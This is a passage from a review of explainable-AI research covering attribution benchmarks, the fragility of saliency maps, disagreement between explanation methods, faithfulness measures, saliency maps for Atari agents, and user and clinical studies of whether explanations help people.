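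ROAR may also favour smooth heatmaps. A new network can predict a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not if the whole region is gone. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested the effect of smoothness using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own method, which draws finer maps. When the researchers blurred those finer maps, the two methods performed about equally, although blurring adds no information about the network.

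ROAR also takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues created 540 edited datasets, including some in which they kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each. Because of the compute required, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran the test only on CIFAR-10, where integrated gradients did poorly and Grad-CAM did well. The paper notes that integrated gradients nevertheless satisfies completeness and sensitivity, and concludes that axioms cannot replace benchmarks. This is partly fair, but a method can satisfy completeness and fail ROAR, or the reverse, because completeness concerns the sum of the attributions and ROAR concerns their order.

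### How much a heatmap changes when the image barely does

Explanations can also differ greatly between two nearly identical images with the same classification. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested this on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small classifier had labelled correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on a scale that normally has 256 levels, which is hard for a person to see. The classifier's labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still among the top 1,000, whether importance was measured by gradients, DeepLIFT or integrated gradients.

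Explanations that point to influential training examples were less sensitive to random changes, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the original and new rankings. Ghorbani and colleagues also showed that deliberately chosen changes can alter both kinds of explanation much more than random ones.

The small network f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) shows how this can happen. At (0.50, 0.49) the output is 0.99 and the gradient is 1 for each feature. At (0.51, 0.50) the output is only 0.01 higher, but both gradients are 0. With integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0), the attributions hardly change, from 0.50 and 0.49 to about 0.505 and 0.495, because the method averages the gradients along the whole path. Integrated gradients was also the hardest of the three methods to disrupt in the experiments.

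When the input to a smooth network changes by δ, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model H is zero, so the explanation never changes. In a curved function with many inputs, tiny changes to thousands of inputs can add up to a large change in the gradient. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found that explanations were more robust for the smaller CIFAR-10 images than for ImageNet images.

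Their own discussion contains the best reply to the criticism. A gradient map is meant to show how sensitive the network is at one exact input, and it does so correctly both before and after the change, so the fragility is in the network itself. The gradient is therefore accurate, but that doesn't make the map more useful to a doctor who wants to know where on an X-ray to look. If invisible noise can replace most of the highlighted pixels, the doctor should not give much weight to any one of them.

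### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply more than one explanation method to the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree.

The interviewees did not mind if the numbers differed, and 24 said values from different methods are not directly comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest (21 people), whether each feature counted for or against the prediction (19), the order of the top features (18), and the relative order of particular features such as salary and credit score (16). Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these concerns.

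Suppose two methods explain why a model refused a loan, with positive values counting towards refusal. Method A gives debt 0.5, income −0.3 and age 0.1. Method B gives debt 0.4, age −0.3 and income −0.2. All other features get values closer to zero, and k, the number of top features compared, is 3.

| Measure | What it computes | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both methods name | 1 |
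| Rank agreement | Share that both name in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both name with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over chosen features (here, these three) | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features in the same relative order | 2/3 |

They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on three kinds of data. The first was tabular data, made up of records of criminal defendants, with seven features each, and loan applicants, with 20 each. On the defendants' records, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the first two methods disagreed strongly with the other two. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs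 of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple records.

Agreement was worse for a network that sorts news articles by topic. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical text, and rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole patches or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

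Some of these figures need to be compared with chance. For the defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Any two sets of five must share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and two random sets would average 0.71. The slightly higher scores they found on this measure may therefore mean very little. For the news articles, random sets would share about a quarter of the words, so the 0.61 for gradients and gradient times input shows more agreement than chance would produce.

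Finally, they showed about 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same defendant. In 68% of responses, people said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked how they settled such cases, 86% of responses either gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know. Kernel SHAP was a common favourite, chosen 66.7% of the time.

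Much of this disagreement is not a sign of error, because the methods measure different things. The pairs that agreed in the study are largely the ones we would expect from their definitions. But this helps only people who know which of these things they want to measure, and the survey suggests that many do not.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responded by making agreement between explanation methods an adjustable part of a model's training. This spares users the confusion of conflicting explanations, but it also changes the model, so the explanations no longer describe the one that ordinary training would have produced. Two methods can also agree and both be wrong, and their agreement is reassuring mainly when the model wasn't trained to produce it.

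### Three measures of faithfulness

When explanation methods disagree, a natural next step is to measure which one is more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg had left the field to work out how to measure degrees of faithfulness, and researchers have since proposed many measures. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three well-known measures can contradict each other. In the formulas, s is the model's score for the class it predicted for the input x.

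Infidelity tests whether attributions φ predict how the score changes when someone subtracts a change I from the input:

INFD = E[ (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ]

The average runs over changes drawn from some chosen distribution, and lower is better. Here φ gives an effect per unit of change.

The other two measures apply to a rationale R, which is a set of features that an explanation singles out, such as the top k. Sufficiency tests whether those features alone are enough to keep the score up, and lower is better:

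SUFF = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

Comprehensiveness tests whether the score falls without them, and higher is better:

COMP = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

For the small network at (2, 1), with removed features set to 0, a rationale that names only x1 gets the best possible sufficiency and the worst comprehensiveness. Both scores are 0, because the output stays at 1 whether x1 is the only feature kept or the only one removed. Infidelity depends on the chosen input changes. The blank gradient map gets a perfect infidelity of 0 if each change removes only one feature, because the output stays at 1, but it gets an infidelity of 1 if the changes remove both features at once.

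Shanklin and colleagues go further and show that each pair of measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features, which are all present in the input. The score is 20 with all four, and it falls by 12, 3, 2 or 1 when features 1, 2, 3 or 4 respectively are removed alone. The scores with two features present are:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
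| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

The table compares three explanations. Infidelity uses each explanation's attributions, and the other measures use its two highest-ranked features. The best value in each column is in bold.

| Explanation | Attributions | Top two | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
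| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of removing each feature on its own, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 add almost nothing to the score without the others, so A's sufficiency is the worst of the three. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves only that weak pair, so C has the best comprehensiveness. B has the best sufficiency. A different explanation is therefore best on each measure, even though the calculations are correct and adding a feature never lowers the score.

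Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be accurate only relative to a definite claim, and that a list of features does not specify one. A lender who gives debt and income as the reasons for refusing a loan might mean that those two alone would have led to a refusal, or that the applicant would have done better without them. Sufficiency tests the first claim and comprehensiveness the second. Shanklin and colleagues restate eight measures in a common form, which specifies which inputs to compare, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. In their view, the purpose of an explanation should determine these choices, and for a refused loan that purpose includes meeting the legal duty to state the principal reasons.

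The proof uses a constructed example, so it shows that such conflicts are possible but not how common they are. In practice, measurement error can still explain some disagreements, for example when deleting words produces text unlike anything in the training data. Even so, the choice of measure can sometimes determine which method scores better, so a claim that one method is "more faithful" than another is incomplete unless it names the measure.

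### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found small regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, and some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem and a deeper one. The researchers gave BERT, a language model, entirely random weights, so it had learned nothing about sentiment. They then ran 300 film-review sentences through it and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each sentence was positive or negative. Many correlations passed the usual threshold for significance. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations,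 also predicted the sentiment with better than trivial accuracy.

The paper acknowledges that this is an easy case, because the standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe can succeed because random weights scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them. It would be a mistake to conclude from this success that the network itself computes sentiment, and the paper distinguishes this kind of mistake from three others.

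| Problem | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Another random seed or dataset gives a different explanation | Repeat the analysis, correct for multiple tests and report the spread |
| Poor fit | Even the best short list of words predicts the model's behaviour badly | Report how much error remains |
| Several explanations fit | Two incompatible accounts explain the results equally well | Report both, or run experiments that separate them |
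| The claim goes beyond the measurement | A probe can detect sentiment, so a report claims that the network uses it | Compare with a network that cannot have learned it |

The last remedy turns Adebayo and colleagues' comparison into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same analysis to the trained network and to, say, 20 copies with random weights. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, its result would be stronger than all 20 only one time in 21, which gives a p-value just under 0.05. For a probe, this tests whether training added anything. Randomising a single block of layers shows whether the result depends on that block, and analysing a partly trained network shows whether the result was already present early in training. Several of these comparisons need no retraining, so they are practical even for large models.

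The paper also argues that explanations should come with stated uncertainty, as the results of clinical trials do. A study would report the range of explanations that remain plausible given the data, instead of a single heatmap or list of important parts. To the reply that better methods will solve these problems, the paper answers that many improvements so far, such as limiting probe complexity, were statistical remedies under other names. That seems right for estimation error. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, and studies of what people understand from an explanation.

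Statistical tests help much less with the third problem, which the paper describes as the most serious. In the small network at (2, 1), "x1 produced the output" and "x2 produced the output" both fit an experiment in which a researcher keeps one feature and removes the other. Repeating that experiment a thousand times would nearly eliminate the measurement uncertainty, but both explanations would still fit the results. The researcher would have to remove each feature in turn, and then both, to find out that no single feature is responsible.

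## Explaining the actions of game-playing agents (2018–2020)

A network that plays a video game outputs an action instead of a label. Researchers train such networks with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, and call them agents. At each step the agent receives an observation, typically the current screen, and chooses an action, such as moving a paddle up. Some actions lead to a reward, such as a point, and training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which usually gives each possible action a probability. Many agents also output a value estimate, a single number estimating how much reward is still to come.

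Heatmap methods apply to an agent's actions as they do to a classifier's labels, and papers on agents usually call the results saliency maps. Researchers have used these maps to make more ambitious claims about agents than they make about classifiers, for example that an agent aims at a target or tracks an enemy over many frames. Such claims are harder to infer from a heatmap than the location of a dog in an image, but they are easier to test because a researcher can change the game and see what the agent does.

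### Blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained agents to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. A single network produced both the policy (the "actor") and the value estimate (the "critic"). To find out which parts of a frame mattered, they blurred one small spot at a time:

blurred frame = I · (1 − M) + A · M

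Here I is the original frame and A is a blurred copy of all of it. The mask M is largest at the chosen spot and falls smoothly towards 0 around it, so only that spot changes. The two scores for the spot are

actor score = ½ Σ (logit for each action before − logit after)²

critic score = ½ (value estimate before − value estimate after)²

On a frame of 80 by 80 pixels, testing every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 runs of the network.

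Suppose the logits for "up", "down" and "stay" are 2, 0 and 1, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 0 and 1. The actor score is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the blur raised "up" to 3, so the map doesn't show which action the ball made more likely. If the blur added 1 to all three logits, the score would be 1.5, although softmax would give the same probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because the maps were sharper, but this means a bright spot may mark part of the image that has no effect on what the agent does.

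### What the maps suggested

Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. When the researchers watched it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But the maps showed that, as the ball approached, the actor score was high around the agent's own paddle and low almost everywhere else, even at the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had instead learned a fixed sequence of moves that worked against this one predictable opponent.

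That reading is plausible, but the method blurs only the current frame, and this network had a memory of earlier ones. Blurring the ball might instead change little because the earlier frames had already shown where it was going.

In Space Invaders, first the actor and then the critic responded to a particular alien before the agent shot it, which looked like aiming. Maps of half-trained agents lacked this pattern, and the researchers inferred that those agents were firing upwards without a target. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce around behind it. The critic began to respond to the site of the future tunnel within 20 frames and kept responding for the next 70.

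The maps also helped researchers diagnose agents that played badly. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to respond to the corridors they had cleared but not to the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they noticed that the agents received no penalty when a ghost caught them. They could easily confirm this cause in the reward rule, whether or not the maps were accurate.

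### Planted hints

Greydanus and colleagues tested their maps in an experiment where they knew in advance what the maps should show. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the move a strong agent would make, and trained new agents to predict that move. Control agents received the same training with random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. In all three games, the maps highlighted the hint pixels only for the agents given real hints.

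This is much better evidence than the stories about aiming and tunnelling. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that it is also the only case in which the paper verified its maps. The hints were an easy test, though, because they stayed in one place, contained the whole answer and were unrelated to the rest of the picture.

The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one hint-reading agent and one control agent playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. Each time, they asked the students which agent had the more robust strategy.

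| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The hint-reading agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The maps helped, but 13 of the 31 students still did not pick the sound agent. Like the wolf and husky experiment with LIME, the study had no control group to measure the effect of a second viewing. After seeing the maps, 67.7% said the hint-reading agent mainly used the hint pixels.

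### From a map to a testable claim

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had been using saliency maps. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in all. Forty of these claims were proposed explanations of what the agent had learned. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence, and none of the three was from Greydanus and colleagues, who had made eight of the claims.

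Some claims were impossible to test as written. One paper reported that an agent in a submarine game had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. It is unclear what observation could show that a network had not "misunderstood" something. Other researchers were able to test their suspicion that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. They placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent left it uneaten and carried on as in training, which supported their suspicion.

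Atrey and colleagues propose that every claim should name the objects that are bright on the saliency map, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that results. A researcher can then test the claim by editing the game. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object and the number on the scoreboard. The game itself draws the frame after each edit, so the edits never produce an image that the game could not draw, such as a blurred ball. They trained their own agents and tested three hypotheses, using gradient maps, blur maps and maps made by masking whole objects.

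Their most informative case comes from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. On the maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. This was surprising, since the number on the scoreboard doesn't affect the game. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score as a guide to where it was on a memorised route. To test it, they falsified the display in four ways:

- They reset the score to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
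- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They held it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The agent played 50 games of up to 1,000 steps in each condition. All four edits to the displayed score changed the total reward, typically because the agent died early, and the agent played worst when the displayed score jumped around. Yet the score stayed about as bright on the object maps as in the unedited game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

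Falsifying the score harmed the agent's play, so the map had correctly marked the score as important. But the map could not show how the agent used the score, or distinguish games in which this use worked from those in which it led to an early death. The memorised-route hypothesis remains possible, but an unfamiliar number might also have disrupted the network in some other way, and the edits do not show which explanation is correct.

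The Breakout hypothesis was that the agent had learned to recognise a partly dug tunnel and aim at it. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should move the bright region in the saliency map with it. Instead, shifting the bricks left made the tunnel dimmer, and shifting them right made it brighter. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern. The brightness therefore depended heavily on the tunnel's position, not just on its being a tunnel.

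The third hypothesis was that an Amidar agent responded to enemies when they came close. In ordinary play, nearer enemies tended to be brighter on the blur maps, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13 with no consistent direction, so a viewer could have seen a real pattern in the maps but been wrong about its cause.

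The tests supported none of the three hypotheses, and Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring hypotheses, not for explaining behaviour. This is good advice, but they tested only three hypotheses, chosen for being popular or interesting, so the results cannot show how many of the 46 claims are false. In the tunnel and enemy tests, they also measured only the maps, without checking whether the agent still aimed at the shifted tunnel or avoided the relocated enemy. The results therefore show that the maps were poor evidence that the agents used these strategies, but the agents may have used them anyway.

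### Checking an explanation by editing the agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, tested an explanation by changing the network instead of the game. Their agent played CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. Only the coin gives a reward, so the value estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level.

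They explained this estimate in terms of a hidden layer, the third of five convolutional layers:

1. Apply integrated gradients to the layer's activations instead of the pixels, with all activations at 0 as the baseline.
2. Summarise the layer's 32 channels as a few weighted combinations that account for most of the attribution.
3. Find the patches of game screen that activate each combination most strongly, and label it by hand ("coin", "buzzsaw", "enemy moving left").

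The resulting display shows which objects raise or lower the estimate in each frame. For one frame, the estimate dropped from 94% to 85% because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent's crouching grey-blue figure.

To check the labels, they blinded the agent to one feature at a time. If v is the feature's direction among the channels, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

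where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the activations that lies along v. With three channels and v = (0, 1, 0), for example, the activations (4, 3, 2) become (4, 0, 2). They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused it to fail.

| Version of the agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
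| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly increased the failures expected from its label. Failures involving enemies moving right also increased, possibly because enemies can turn round. These results support the labels more strongly than a plausible picture would, because the failures would not have matched a wrong label.

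The explanation was still incomplete. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels. The edit therefore had only about two fifths of that effect, and repeating the procedure raised this to at most about half without damaging the agent's other abilities. The network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the display did not show.

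The edits also test a feature's effect over thousands of levels, so they don't check every attribution in a single frame. Some attributions had the wrong sign, with buzzsaws apparently raising the estimate. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlated objects are responsible. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. A network that should raise its estimate by 2% there could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The estimates would be almost the same, but in the second case the display would show walls lowering the estimate.

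The method may also need an agent trained on many levels. When the researchers trained agents on only 100 levels, they judged about 20% of the features interpretable on average, compared with 84% for agents trained on 100,000. They propose that interpretable features arise when the training data are diverse enough, but call this hypothesis "highly unproven". The two judges often disagreed. For one agent, one judge rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. The judges could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on.

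### Newer agents

Researchers continued to use saliency maps after *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works on saliency maps for agents, most of them tested on Atari games. Some recent studies combine the maps with experiments.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) compared Breakout agents trained with four algorithms. They summed layer-wise relevance propagation scores over each object and averaged them over 50 frames. The bricks received about 60% of the relevance in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn to predict the reward each action will bring, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. If these figures reflect what the agents rely on, changing the colour of the bricks should harm the DQN and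 QR-DQN agents much more, and it did. Their scores fell close to zero at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had received little relevance, made no measurable difference to any of the agents.

Here the maps were used to make a prediction that could have failed, and the heavy reliance on bricks also appeared in three other heatmap methods. But the prediction concerns an agent's average reliance on an object, so it does not show that the map for any single frame explains the agent's action in that frame.

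A map can also make an agent look sounder than it is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes Pong agents whose maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But the agents had learned to estimate the ball's height from the paddle of the built-in opponent, which follows the ball up and down. Hiding the opponent or changing its behaviour made them play worse. One such edit overwrites the game's memory so that the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. A person would find this version no harder, and every frame still looks like ordinary Pong. The map correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle but could not show that the agent was using it as a substitute for the ball.

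Maier and colleagues want to test explanation methods on a system whose workings are completely known. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program through which gradients can flow, and its memory and screen match those of a reference emulator exactly on all 64 games they tried. A researcher can use a method to identify which byte of the game's code produced a given pixel, then check the result against the correct answer. So far, the team has shown only that gradients can trace the path from joystick to screen. They also model the console rather than an agent playing on it, so a method that explains the console correctly could still be wrong about a trained network.

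## Whether explanations help the people who receive them (2018–2026)

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping the person who reads it, and a false explanation can still be useful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment about highlighted punctuation. Researchers have therefore also tested explanations on people. Their experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people understand the model well enough to predict what it will do, whether they make better decisions with its help, and whether they trust it more, which is an improvement only if the trust is warranted.

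### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured people's understanding of a model in two ways. In forward simulation, people study examples of the model's outputs and then predict its output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict its output for an edited version of that input. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They made each prediction once without explanations and once with them. One model predicted whether film reviews were positive, and another whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The models were wrong on half of the inputs, so participants could not succeed just by giving the correct answers.

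The study compared five kinds of explanation. On the income data, LIME raised participants' accuracy by 11.25 percentage points from an average of about 71% (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20 points). On the film reviews it added only 1 point, which could easily be chance. Explanations that compared the input with a typical case produced the only other clear gain, 9.53 points in counterfactual simulation. These explanations came from a separate network designed to classify by such comparisons, so the gain is not evidence for post-hoc methods. The study made 20 such tests of whether explanations helped, and about one would pass the usual significance threshold by chance, so the LIME result needs replication.

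An explanation of one decision may not help a person predict another. In one example, a model rated a film review containing the word "bittersweet" as positive. Anchor, a method that looks for words that are enough to fix the model's answer, gave "bittersweet" as the only reason. The review was then edited to replace "bittersweet" with "teary" and change two other words, and the model rated it negative. Anchor's explanation covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it was no help in predicting the new rating. Across all the methods, people predicted the model's answer correctly in only 7 of 13 responses.

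Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had answered as it did. They found no evidence that people who gave higher ratings made better predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. This range allows for a modest relationship, but the result gives little support for using such ratings to judge explanations.

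Participants in that study saw the same examples twice, so any improvement may have come partly from the second look. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this by giving each of 1,150 online participants only one kind of explanation, or none. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images, without explanations. Another group saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the model, to check whether any colourful map would make people pay more attention.

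There were three tasks. The first used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, as in the LIME experiment. The second used one that distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, and the third used an ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the model's answer, averaged over the three tasks.

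| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM's gain of 21 points on the biased classifier is large, and the unrelated maps produced no comparable gain. This is strong evidence that a heatmap can help people learn about a shortcut. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient also helped significantly with the leaves, where participants had no expertise, but no method helped with the foxes.

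Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which parts of an image affect a classifier's decision, but not which features of those parts matter. Someone who learns that a classifier relies on a fox's ears still doesn't know whether it responds to their shape, colour or size. This idea is plausible, and the study found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked alike, but that evidence comes from only three pairs of classes. The study also found that methods with better faithfulness scores were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful, but it used only one measure of faithfulness, and such measures can conflict.

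Some researchers now use language models instead of people to test whether explanations make a model predictable. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can predict correctly without using the explanations. When that happens, their success is not evidence that a person would learn anything from the explanations.

### Finding an unknown flaw

Snow behind a wolf is easy to recognise as a shortcut, but an engineer checking a medical model may not know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation by planting shortcuts in the training data. For example, they trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays after adding a hospital tag to the X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as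 relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays moved more than 85% of them into the pre-puberty category. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

Heatmaps for the flawed networks highlighted the tag when an image contained it. They were much less reliable for the blur, which has no distinct shape to highlight. They also tended to highlight the tag when the network ignored it, so a highlighted tag does not prove that the network relies on it. If an engineer looks only at images without the tag, the heatmaps have no tag to highlight.

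The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw the most influential training images, and others saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a chosen concept, such as stripes, affects the prediction of a class. A control group saw only the classifier's predictions. The table gives the median answers.

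| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning, because no group clearly rejected the flawed model. With a warning, only the TCAV group clearly rejected it. Clear rejection is the right standard if the aim is to keep flawed models out of hospitals. But even without a warning, the SmoothGrad and TCAV groups rated the flawed model one point lower than the sound one, while the control group rated the two the same. The explanations seem to have made people doubtful without helping them identify what was wrong.

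*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut. If the explanations differ, they contain information about the shortcut. But an engineer with only one model has no shortcut-free version to compare it with, and may not notice the shortcut.

### Diagnosing patients

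In medicine, researchers usually test whether explanations help doctors make more accurate diagnoses. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states written cases of hospital patients, together with a model's predictions. They randomly assigned the clinicians to see the predictions with or without heatmap explanations. The researchers used some sound models and some that they had deliberately biased.

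Jabbour and colleagues report that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with predictions and explanations from a sound model than without any AI, though this gain includes any effect of the predictions alone. Predictions from a biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models focusing on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. So an explanation can correctly reveal this kind of flaw in a model without leading a doctor to reject the model's advice.

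The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps added. The predictions accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the further gain from the maps was not statistically significant.

Other results in the review are more favourable, but they concern different outcomes. In an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts, counterfactual images did better than LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation on understanding, trust and satisfaction. In a survey, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for clarity and trust. Such ratings matter to a hospital that wants its staff to use a system, but they don't show that the staff will make better diagnoses with it.

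*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions, but the experiment included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anything that persuades people to follow correct advice will improve their accuracy, whether or not it helps them judge the advice. An experiment can test whether explanations help people judge advice only if it also includes incorrect advice, as the one by Jabbour and colleagues did.

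### Combining the experiments

The most recent meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), combined 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose between given answers. It measured effects in standard deviations of performance so that different tasks could be compared.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
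|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If performance follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 70th, while an effect of 0.09 would move them only to about the 54th. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's predictions, so a study that compares explained AI with no AI provides little evidence about whether the explanations help.

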